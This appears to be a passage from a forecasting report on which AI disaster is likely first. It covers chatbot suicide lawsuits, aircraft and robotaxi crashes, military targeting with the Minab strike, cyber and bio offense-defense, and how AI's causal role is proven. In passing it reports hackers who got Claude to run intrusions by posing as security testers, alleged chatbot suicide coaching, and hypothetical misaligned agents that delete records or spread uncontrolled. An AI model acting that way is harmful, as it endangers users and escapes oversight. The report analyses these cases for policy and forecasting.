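| Independent investigation | Repeated errors | Lawsuits, journalists and state attorneys general |
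| Power to withdraw the product | Number of uses | Mostly the developer's own decision |

The effects of these practices multiply. Suppose a product would kill 100 people a year with no precautions. If testing removes 80% of the errors and a backup stops 99% of the rest, the product kills one person every five years, and the average wait for the first death rises from about four days to five years.

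### Chatbots, suicide and violence

Several families believe that chatbots have already caused deaths. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service where users talk to AI characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the judge let most of her claims go ahead and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. Garcia's lawyers, in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), described the central issue as whether the language model was a defective product. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides whether it would support her claims, so the ruling didn't establish that Garcia's account was true.

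In January 2026, Garcia agreed to settle her case against Character.AI, its two founders and Google without a trial, Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed her suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also settled several other families' suits. Fortune (2026) reported that they had not disclosed the terms and that the filings contained no admission of liability.

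The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, brought the first suit of this kind against OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his loved ones and became his suicide coach. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also said he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. These accounts are partly compatible, because a chatbot could recommend help many times and still make matters worse in other conversations, and a bad answer may do the most harm to someone already at risk.

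A California court grouped 12 suits against OpenAI in February 2026. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs' motion described eight of them, including five over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. By July there were about two dozen suits, and Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that a person of good character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

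Other plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for violence. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). A federal judge let a related suit continue alongside one in state court, but he ruled on whether the cases overlapped too much, not on what ChatGPT had done (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*).

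Families of victims of a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI failed to alert the authorities after flagging the shooter's account for planning gun violence (Michigan Public, 2026). A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

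If ChatGPT did help plan a shooting, that was misuse, because the gunman meant to kill. A suicide that a chatbot encouraged would usually be an accident in the sense used here. Soelberg's case is harder to classify, since he meant to kill his mother but may not have been using ChatGPT to do it.

A chatbot can also bypass a mature regulatory regime by offering a service that the regime normally controls. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers a suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy, who allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. A doctor needs a license to give that advice, and software sold for that purpose might need FDA clearance, but a general-purpose chatbot can give it to anyone who asks.

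No ruling or settlement in these cases establishes that a chatbot caused a death. The number of lawsuits is also not a good estimate of how many deaths chatbots have caused, because some families never learn what a relative told a chatbot, and others may sue over a death that would have happened anyway. But consumer chatbots have already caused at least one death if any plaintiff in the death cases is right about the cause.

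### Lawsuits as a substitute for regulation

Lawsuits give companies a reason to make their products safer, but usually only after someone has been harmed. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, 13 months after Megan Garcia sued the company over her son's death. A regulator that could withdraw products might have acted sooner, though it would first have needed a report of the death and some evidence of the cause.

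Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). In December, a company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the consumer platform with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney won a license to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the platform will keep operating. Bankruptcy can therefore leave a product available under a new owner.

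Character.AI's bankruptcy sale also raises the question of what the new owner may use. Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice in the case. Jones (2026) argued in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the court should delay the sale until it knew whether the company had built its models with data it had no right to use.

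State governments have begun to sue over chatbot safety more broadly. Eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. The states mainly allege that the company promised safety that its products lacked, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Their examples include assistance with violence, dangerous medical advice, and poor tax advice. Iowa also objects to how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. A win for the states could bring something closer to regulation, since a court can order a company to change its conduct. However, nine state courts might not order the same changes.

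### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that automation can kill hundreds of people even under mature safety regulation. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading led a program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. MCAS was conventional software, not AI, but AI controlling an aircraft could fail in a similar way.

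Several of the protections failed together. The aircraft had two of the relevant sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing employees did part of the approval work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation within about four seconds. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, a delay he considered catastrophic.

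The investigation of the first crash began quickly, but the FAA didn't withdraw the aircraft. It told pilots how to respond to the fault while Boeing worked on a correction. The FAA estimated that without a correction there would be about 15 more crashes over the fleet's lifetime, or roughly one every three years. The second crash came 132 days after the first. At that constant rate, the chance of another crash so soon was only about 11%, so the FAA may have been unlucky, or its estimate may have been too low. After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days, and the FAA kept it out of service for 20 months.

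The crashes are consistent with the prediction that early deaths come from lightly regulated products, because airliners had carried automated systems for decades with very few such accidents. But either crash alone would meet a threshold of 50 deaths in one event, unlike scattered chatbot deaths. A regulated sector could therefore still produce the first disaster, even though lightly regulated products are more likely to cause the first deaths.

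### Cars as a partly regulated case

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so no federal agency has to approve a new driver-assistance system before people use it. Federal officials can investigate crashes and demand a recall. In 2024 they concluded that drivers' foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. "Misuse" here means drivers failed to pay attention, so this reference counts the deaths as accidents. They support the prediction about consumer products better than the chatbot cases do, because investigators had physical evidence from the crashes. The earliest of these crashes happened years before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots weren't the first consumer AI involved in deaths.

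Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, face more rules in some places than others. California requires permits to test and operate them. Arizona required little when an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg there in 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and that the employee who was supposed to supervise the car had been looking at her phone. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash.

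The federal government has required companies to report automated-vehicle crashes since 2021, which makes robotaxis unusual among AI products. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo used such data in 2025 to compare the company's robotaxis with human drivers in the same cities. In 56.7 million miles without a human driver, the robotaxis had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths. Waymo's employees chose the comparison method, but outsiders can check many of the crashes in the public reports.

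The study can't establish how often robotaxis kill people, because human drivers would cause fewer than one death on average over the distance it covers. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock at the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The injury figures are still a good reason to doubt that robotaxis will be an early source of mass deaths.

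Crash reports are useful only if companies are honest. In October 2023 another driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging. California suspended the company's permits three weeks after the crash. A similar omission about a private chatbot conversation would be harder to discover, because there may be no witnesses or physical evidence.

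### Military systems and delayed rules in Europe

Armed forces largely approve and investigate their own systems. The EU's AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, and civil safety agencies don't license weapons. A government may also keep its findings secret after an attack such as the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Weak outside oversight would make military AI a likely early source of deaths even if internal tests were good, because soldiers use these systems where a mistake can kill many people at once.

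The EU's AI Act is meant to bring some features of a mature regulatory regime to civilian AI, including risk controls, record-keeping and human oversight. It applies these duties to systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that help run critical infrastructure. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed most of the duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into certain regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

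The delay probably matters more for infrastructure than for chatbots, because the law doesn't classify most chatbots as high-risk. In the invented four-domain example, infrastructure accidents cause 0.05 disasters a year. If the rules would have halved that rate, a 16-month delay adds about 0.03 expected disasters. Existing safety rules for power plants and other facilities still apply in the meantime, so the real effect could be much smaller.

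### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Safety regulation works better against errors than against deliberate harm, because attackers change their behavior to get around new rules. For deliberate harm, forecasters therefore also look at the offense-defense balance, which is whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more.

In Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues that cybersecurity probably favors defenders in the long run. He first explains why software is insecure. Companies earn more from new features than from fixing flaws, and the losses from an attack often fall on other people. Hospitals and city governments can't afford staff to install every update and watch their networks all day. People also fall for tricks like slightly misspelled web addresses.

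Barak expects AI to reduce all three problems. If writing code costs almost nothing, companies no longer have to choose between features and fixes. AI could eventually make it practical to prove mathematically that important programs meet their specifications. AI agents could give small organizations a round-the-clock security team. AI systems also fall for different tricks than people do, so the two together could be harder to fool than either alone.

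The argument about costs is less convincing than the argument about staff. Cheap coding makes new features cheaper as well as fixes, so companies could respond by writing far more software, which would leave more room for flaws. Cheap coding also doesn't make companies pay for the harm that flaws in their software cause others. Small organizations, however, would gain a service they have never had.

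According to the National Academies, any later advantage for defenders depends on sustained investment and coordination. They emphasize that defenders have to protect everything because an attacker needs to find only one weakness. If an attacker tries to break into 1,000 organizations and has a 0.1% chance of succeeding at each, the chance of at least one success is 63%. If AI makes 900 of them perfectly secure but also makes the attacker ten times as likely to break into each of the other 100, the chance is still 63%. Helping the weakest organizations may therefore matter more than further improving the strongest, as Barak also suggests.

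Barak and the National Academies disagree less about the next few years, since he accepts that attackers may adopt AI sooner than defenders. The National Academies say that restricting access to advanced models can give defenders more time, but the restrictions are unlikely to last. They also found no widely accepted way to measure AI's cyber abilities, so it may be hard to tell when the balance between attackers and defenders has shifted.

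### Biological defenses

Barak is less sure which side has the advantage in biology, because both attackers and defenders have to do physical work. A software company can copy a patch to millions of computers in a day, whereas someone has to manufacture a vaccine and inject it into each person. He favors early detection of new viruses, faster vaccines, better protective equipment and stricter screening of DNA orders. He regards chatbots' refusals to answer dangerous questions mainly as a way to gain time to put these measures in place.

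DNA screening is the defense most likely to stop a biological attack before anyone falls ill. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere reported that AI tools could redesign the genes for dangerous proteins so that screening software missed many of them. The software's makers updated it, and it then caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. This is a rare case of defenders finding and largely correcting a weakness before any known attack exploited it. The researchers did not make the proteins, so it's uncertain how many redesigned versions would have been dangerous.

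A new vaccine could save many lives and still arrive too late to prevent an outbreak's first 50 deaths. The first approval of a COVID-19 vaccine after a full trial came about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and an international effort aims to cut this to 100 days. Even in 100 days, infections that doubled every week would grow about 20,000-fold if nothing else slowed them. Vaccine funding is also uncertain. In August 2025, the US government canceled 22 vaccine projects based on mRNA, the technology behind the fastest COVID-19 vaccines.

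### Why a temporary advantage can decide the order

Even if Barak is right about which side will have the advantage in the long run, a few years in which attackers have it could be enough to make a cyberattack the first AI disaster.

The four-domain example can show how much the length of this period matters. Suppose AI immediately triples the cyberattack hazard rate from 0.06 to 0.18 disasters a year. After some time, defenders cut the rate to 0.006, a tenth of its original value. The other three rates stay fixed.

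| How long attackers have the advantage | Chance that a cyberattack is the first disaster | Chance that an infrastructure accident is |
|---|---|---|
| No time at all | 8% | 70% |
| One year | 23% | 60% |
| Three years | 42% | 44% |
| Five years | 54% | 35% |

In every row, defenders eventually make cyberattacks much rarer than they were before AI. But if attackers have the advantage for five years, a cyberattack is still more likely than not to be the first disaster. Predicting the order of disasters therefore requires knowing how long attackers will stay ahead, and neither Barak nor the National Academies gives a date for when defenders will overtake them.

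Giving defenders early access to new models could shorten that period, and Barak wants AI companies and governments to do more of this kind of work. It would help most if defenders also had time to install the fixes they found, since a month's head start would do little for a hospital that takes three months to update its computers.

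## Detecting and proving AI's part in a disaster

People usually know that a disaster has happened long before they know whether AI contributed to it. Investigators may have to reconstruct what a program recommended, who relied on it and what would have happened without it. How often they succeed affects how many people risk an attack and which events the public counts as AI disasters.

### Finding the attacker and finding the AI

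Fear of being identified deters some attackers. If a gang expects to make $2 million from an attack and considers arrest as bad as losing $10 million, the attack is worthwhile only if the chance of arrest is below 20%. Governments similarly deter one another by threatening to retaliate. Such threats work poorly against people who expect to die or who want the credit, and they can't prevent accidents, which are unintended. Better attribution should therefore lower the hazard rate more for misuse than for accidents.

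Deterrence depends on finding out who was responsible, while recognizing an AI disaster depends on establishing what the AI did. Investigators can do one without the other. An intelligence agency might trace an attack to a foreign government without learning that its hackers used a model. Engineers might prove that AI software caused a blackout even though no single person was to blame.

### Three tests of AI's role

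Lawyers often use a "but-for" test of causation, which here is whether the harm would have happened without AI. A looser test is whether AI contributed materially, and the loosest is whether AI was present at all. Suppose a hacker gets into a hospital's network by sending an email that a chatbot wrote. AI was present, and it contributed materially if the email persuaded an employee to give up a password. But the but-for test is met only if the hacker couldn't have written an equally good email or found another way in.

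The but-for test is hard to apply to a single attack even when AI's overall effect is known. If AI raises the number of successful attacks of some kind from 100 to 140 a year, about 40 of the 140, or 29%, would not have succeeded without it. Judging by the statistics alone, AI probably wasn't necessary for any given one of them. AI would have to more than double the number of successful attacks before a typical one passed the test on the balance of probabilities. The laboratory trial of novices put AI's effect on a typical task at about 1.4 times. An uplift of that size could cause many disasters without anyone being able to prove it in a particular case, unless chat records or a confession provided the evidence.

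The test also gives a strange result when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. If an analyst and an AI system independently mistake a school for a barracks, the mistake would still have occurred if only one of them had made it, so under the test neither counts as a cause.

### What databases and forecasting questions count

No consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The OECD's monitor of AI incidents uses the OECD's own broad definition, which includes events where AI leads to harm "directly or indirectly". Language models apply this definition to news articles, and the OECD doesn't independently verify what the articles report, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

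The AI Incident Database, a public collection with human editors, uses a stricter rule. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. AI need not be the only cause or the main one, and a failure to act can count. Editors leave out cases that involve AI but in which it didn't contribute to the harm, such as a leak of AI training data through ordinary security failures. The database records allegations and doesn't try to rule on every factual claim.

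Forecasting questions vary more in the proof they require. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries before July 2026. Credible reporting that described the attack as "AI-powered" or something similar was enough to establish AI's part. The state's part was harder to establish, because it required a formal assessment by a government, a major security company or a similar body. An outage of at least two hours or a loss of at least $1 million counted as significant disruption.

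The question resolved "No", but it would have resolved the same way if an attack had occurred and nobody had traced it to a state. The final forecast of 4% isn't very informative either, because it was made just before the question closed, when there was almost no time left for another attack. By contrast, the question's background material cites a survey in which half the respondents at infrastructure organizations said they had faced an AI-powered attack within a year. Victims can rarely see which tools an attacker used, so many of those answers may have been guesses.

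Two prediction markets exclude much of what the databases include. *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, which also has a threshold of 100 deaths, doesn't count incidents in which people use AI merely as a tool or research assistant. *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* a million deaths excludes any incident whose operators knew the risk and ignored it. Forecasting Research words the LEAP question in terms of an "AI-driven" event.

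The table applies each rule to a person who uses AI as an assistant in planning an attack that kills 100 people.

| Rule | What AI must have done | Does the attack count? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | Led to harm directly or indirectly | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Made a difference without which the harm probably wouldn't have occurred in the same way | Only if the AI's help mattered |
| RAND question | Played a substantial part in a state's cyberattack on infrastructure | Only if it was such an attack and someone attributed it |
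| LEAP question | "Driven" the event | Unclear |
| Market on 100 deaths or $1 billion | Had more control than a tool or research assistant | No |
| Market on rogue AI | Acted in a way its operators could not reasonably predict | No |

A forecaster who checks a prediction against one of the databases may therefore count different events from those in the question. As developers publish more warnings about misaligned AI, it also becomes easier to argue that operators knew the risk, so fewer disasters would qualify in the market on rogue AI.

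### How the chance of proof can reverse the order

To predict which AI disaster people will recognize first, a forecaster multiplies each hazard rate by the chance of proof:

recognized rate = hazard rate × chance that investigators prove AI's part

In the invented four-domain example, suppose investigators prove AI's part in 30% of the disastrous cyberattacks and 90% of the infrastructure accidents. This gap is plausible because a utility knows what software it installed, while an attacker tries to hide.

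| Domain | Disasters per year | Chance of proof | Recognized disasters per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 0.06 | 30% | 0.018 |
| Infrastructure accident | 0.05 | 90% | 0.045 |

Between these two domains, a cyberattack has a 55% chance of being the first disaster but only a 29% chance of being the first recognized one. Investigators would have to prove AI's part in more than 75% of the cyberattacks for a cyberattack to be the more likely first recognized disaster.

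The median wait is 6.3 years for the first disaster and 11 years for the first recognized one, and there is a 43% chance that the first disaster is never recognized. Slow investigations affect which domain is recognized first less than failed investigations do. If proof took three years longer for infrastructure accidents than for cyberattacks, the chance that a cyberattack is recognized first would rise only from 29% to 32%.

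### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its model Claude to break into organizations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and a handful of successful intrusions. The hackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

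Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the hackers' tactical work. It could make this estimate because their requests passed through its service. At the peak there were thousands of requests, several per second, which is too fast for a person to direct each one. The victims had much less evidence. The hackers relied mostly on freely available security tools that human intruders also use, so traces in a victim's network might show a fast intrusion without showing that AI had run it.

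The 80% to 90% figure measures AI's share of the work, not whether the campaign needed AI. AI clearly contributed materially. The but-for test is harder to settle, because a well-funded state group could perhaps have attacked the same targets with more staff. The campaign would not have counted toward the RAND question, which excluded espionage that doesn't disrupt operations.

Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, and nobody holds comparable records for open-weight models. Known cases of AI misuse therefore probably overrepresent models that a company hosts and monitors. If attackers moved to open-weight models, the number of proven AI attacks could fall while the true number rose.

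### The school strike in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The death toll is about three times the LEAP panel's threshold of 50, so if AI played a large enough part in the strike, a disaster that meets the threshold has already happened.

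Most accounts agree that the underlying mistake was an outdated record. The site had once been a military facility, but satellite images from 2018 showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main military database, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), which relays American press reports. The false information therefore seems to have come from people and badly connected databases, though how AI affected its use is still disputed.

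Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who thought the compound had probably been on a target list that analysts compiled over decades. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer comparison of images or even an internet search could have revealed the school. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame. It also reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with the Maven Smart System, the military's targeting software from Palantir, to identify points of interest.

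Later reports described a larger role for Maven. Sources involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the school site as a target for the first day, and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. The software had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. EconoTimes, summarizing the Bloomberg investigation, adds that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site.

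凤凰网 reports that some staff had also expected Maven to flag outdated information, while Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it. CNN's sources instead said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to recheck old intelligence and that officials ignored them to save time, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

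These accounts can largely be true together, and AI was present in all of them. If Bloomberg's sources are right, it also contributed materially by putting the site forward and speeding up the selection. The but-for test depends on what planners would have done without Maven. If they would have struck every site on the old list that day anyway, the software made little difference. If slower work would have given someone time to check the site, or kept it off the first day's list, the software may have been decisive. So far, there is much better evidence that the software contributed to the strike than that it was necessary for it.

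David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision, but AI could still have influenced it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such software narrows the options before a person chooses. If the people involved believed they were attacking a military site, the strike was an accident in the sense used here, although the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime.

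Outsiders have established much more about the victims than about the software. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) describes how the research group documented the names and ages of the dead from open sources. Open sources can't reveal what Maven displayed to its users. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July. The Pentagon still hadn't published them in late October.

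A forecaster who accepts material contribution could reasonably conclude that military AI has already produced the first disaster with at least 50 deaths, while one who requires the but-for test would need better evidence. The LEAP panel answered its question about three months after the Minab strike and gave only moderate odds of an event by 2031, so most members either didn't count the strike or took the question to cover only later events.

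### An attack nobody could attribute

RAND, an American policy research organization, has studied what officials might do before they know who is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025 and used a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". Participants played the president's senior security advisers. About a third of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and most of the others were policy analysts.

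They first faced a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody could tell them who had done it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread through computer systems worldwide.

The participants wanted different responses depending on who or what had caused the attack. If China had launched it, they would treat it as an act of war and try to prevent further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted China in an international coalition. If a rogue AI had caused it, they thought they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

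Mistaken attribution could therefore turn a disaster caused by misaligned AI into a war, and historians might record the war as the larger event. Participants found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. They also wanted ways to trace an agent to its owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. The exercises can't show how long attribution would really take, because the researchers decided in advance that the answer would arrive after a week.

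### Errors in both directions

Automated records can attribute harm to AI on weak evidence. The machine-written summary of *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor, states that an AI system, "reportedly Claude", caused the fatal error in Minab. The same entry classifies the event as a hazard and states that no harm has occurred. This contradiction probably arises because an entry takes the most common label among its articles, and only one of the six articles here was about the strike. Most of the others covered Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon or possible future dangers.

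The monitor also counts the strike more than once. OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026) and *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* (2026) also cover it. The OECD warns that articles appearing more than four days after an event are likely to be recorded as a separate event. Long investigations therefore produce duplicates, which inflate the apparent number of disasters in whichever domain gets the most coverage.

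The AI Incident Database uses more careful wording but has a similar problem with its labels. The human-written title of *Incident 1492* describes Maven as "reportedly implicated", but an automated classifier lists AI as the main cause, even though one of the two news articles in the record argues that AI got the blame for a deeper problem.

False blame can change which kind of AI disaster is likely to be recognized first. Suppose cyberattacks that don't involve AI cause another 0.3 disasters a year, and the press wrongly blames AI for 10% of them. Those errors raise the recognized rate for cyberattacks from 0.018 to 0.048 a year, above the 0.045 for infrastructure accidents. A cyberattack would again seem more likely than an infrastructure accident to be the first AI disaster, but five in eight of the recognized cyberattack disasters would have been wrongly blamed on AI.

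The opposite error, blaming people for what an AI did, is likely to hide misaligned AI in particular. If an agent deletes a hospital's records to finish a task, investigators may blame the employee who gave it access. If it breaks into another company's network, the victim may assume that a human hacker sent it. Atherton and McGregor suggest that editors sort incidents into misuse, failure and security, with no category for misalignment. In an early review of 100 incidents by the AI Incident Database, coders couldn't tell in 24 cases whether the harm was deliberate or accidental. Telling a mistaken AI from a misaligned one is even harder, as Anthropic's changed view of the Claude Mythos 5 intrusion showed.

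### Logs, reporting duties and independent investigation

A useful log for a system like Maven would record what data it used, how old they were, what it recommended, which warnings appeared and what each person did next. In the Minab case, such a log could show whether Maven had recommended the school site and whether anyone had seen a warning. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend keeping logs and readable records of an AI's reasoning, and naming a person accountable for each attack. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons doesn't cover software that only advises.

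Investigators can't tell from a log alone what would have happened without AI. They would also need to rerun the decision with the AI's recommendation removed or the data corrected, much as Anthropic reran its model with altered evidence. For a military strike, they could at least ask planners who hadn't seen the recommendation to choose targets from the same files.

Reporting duties would help most with failures that cause no visible damage. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counts near misses as incidents. The AI Incident Database counts them only if something outside the system prevented the harm, so a robot that behaves dangerously and then shuts itself down usually doesn't qualify. Its editors also normally exclude errors confined to testing. Requiring developers to report such cases could reveal misaligned behavior that public databases miss.

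Independent investigators could also publish findings sooner. Bloomberg reported in October that senior Pentagon officials planned to delay publishing the Minab findings until after the midterm elections. An outside body with access to classified records might have published at least a conclusion about Maven's part by then.

These measures would help more in some domains than in others. A government can require a utility or an army to keep logs, but a criminal with an open-weight model will ignore the rule. If the new rules raised the chance of proof from 30% to 60% for cyberattacks and from 90% to 100% for infrastructure accidents, the recognized rates would be 0.036 and 0.05. People would recognize more AI disasters than before, but infrastructure accidents would still appear to be the greater danger even though cyberattacks were more frequent.

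## How the size of the disaster changes the order

A domain that produces many small disasters may almost never produce a large one. Any ranking of domains therefore applies to one harm threshold, and raising the threshold may reverse the order. To find where the order changes, a forecaster needs to estimate how often each domain causes losses above each threshold.

### Frequency-severity curves

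Nuclear engineers developed the standard tool for this. Reactor designers used to plan for the worst accident they considered credible and ignore anything worse. In 1967 Reginald Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed looking at the whole range of accidents instead. He plotted the likelihood of an accident against the amount of radioactive iodine it would release, and drew a line between acceptable and unacceptable combinations.

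The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used frequency-severity curves, which show how often events exceed each size. These curves always slope downward, because every event that kills at least 1,000 people also counts as one that kills at least 100. The study estimated that an air crash kills at least 100 people in the United States about once every two years, and an earthquake does so about once every 20 years. For at least 1,000 deaths, its estimates were once every 2,000 years for air crashes and once every 50 years for earthquakes.

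If these rates are constant and independent, there is a 91% chance that an air crash will kill 100 people before an earthquake does, but only a 2% chance that an air crash will be the first to kill 1,000. The odds change because an airliner carries a few hundred people, while an earthquake can hit a whole city.

The study also estimated that 100 reactors would cause an accident with at least 100 deaths only once in 100,000 years. Nobody could count such accidents, so the researchers calculated the figure from the failure rates of individual parts. A review committee concluded in 1978 that they had greatly understated the uncertainty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the Three Mile Island accident. Anyone who calculates the chance of an AI disaster from its separate steps faces the same difficulty in estimating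 the uncertainty.

### Heavy tails and the crossing point

Damage has a heavy tail if very large events are rare but account for much of the total. The simplest model of a heavy tail is a power law:

events per year above size x = N × (x ÷ x₀)^(−a)

Here N is the number of events per year above some reference size x₀, and a is the tail exponent. Events above ten times a given size are 10^a times as rare as events above that size, which is about 32 times when a is 1.5 and about 3 times when a is 0.5. A smaller exponent therefore means a heavier tail. Some papers give an exponent that is larger by one because they describe the density of events at each size instead of the number above it.

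In an invented example, domain A has 10 events a year above $10 million and an exponent of 1.5. Domain B has 0.1 such events a year and an exponent of 0.5.

| Harm threshold | Domain A, events per year | Domain B, events per year | Chance that A is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10 | 0.1 | 99% |
| $100 million | 0.32 | 0.032 | 91% |
| $1 billion | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% |
| $10 billion | 0.00032 | 0.0032 | 9% |
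| $100 billion | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 1% |

A is 100 times as frequent as B at $10 million, and B is 100 times as frequent as A at $100 billion. The curves cross at $1 billion, where each domain produces one event per century. In general, they cross at

x₀ × (N_A ÷ N_B)^(1 ÷ (a_A − a_B))

Real losses have an upper limit, so no power law holds for losses of every size. A pathogen, for example, can't kill more people than are alive. If B's losses could never exceed $50 billion, the first $100 billion loss would have to come from A, even though A has the thinner tail. A forecaster therefore needs to know the maximum loss for each curve as well as how steep the curve is.

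### What researchers have found about real tails

Researchers have fitted power laws to several kinds of disaster that resemble the AI risk domains.

| Kind of event | Measure of size | Fitted tail exponent | How much rarer events above ten times the size are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks | Deaths | About 1.4 | 25 times |
| Data breaches | People whose data leaked | About 0.7 | 5 times |
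| Nuclear accidents since 1979 | Cost | 0.5 to 0.6 | 3 to 4 times |
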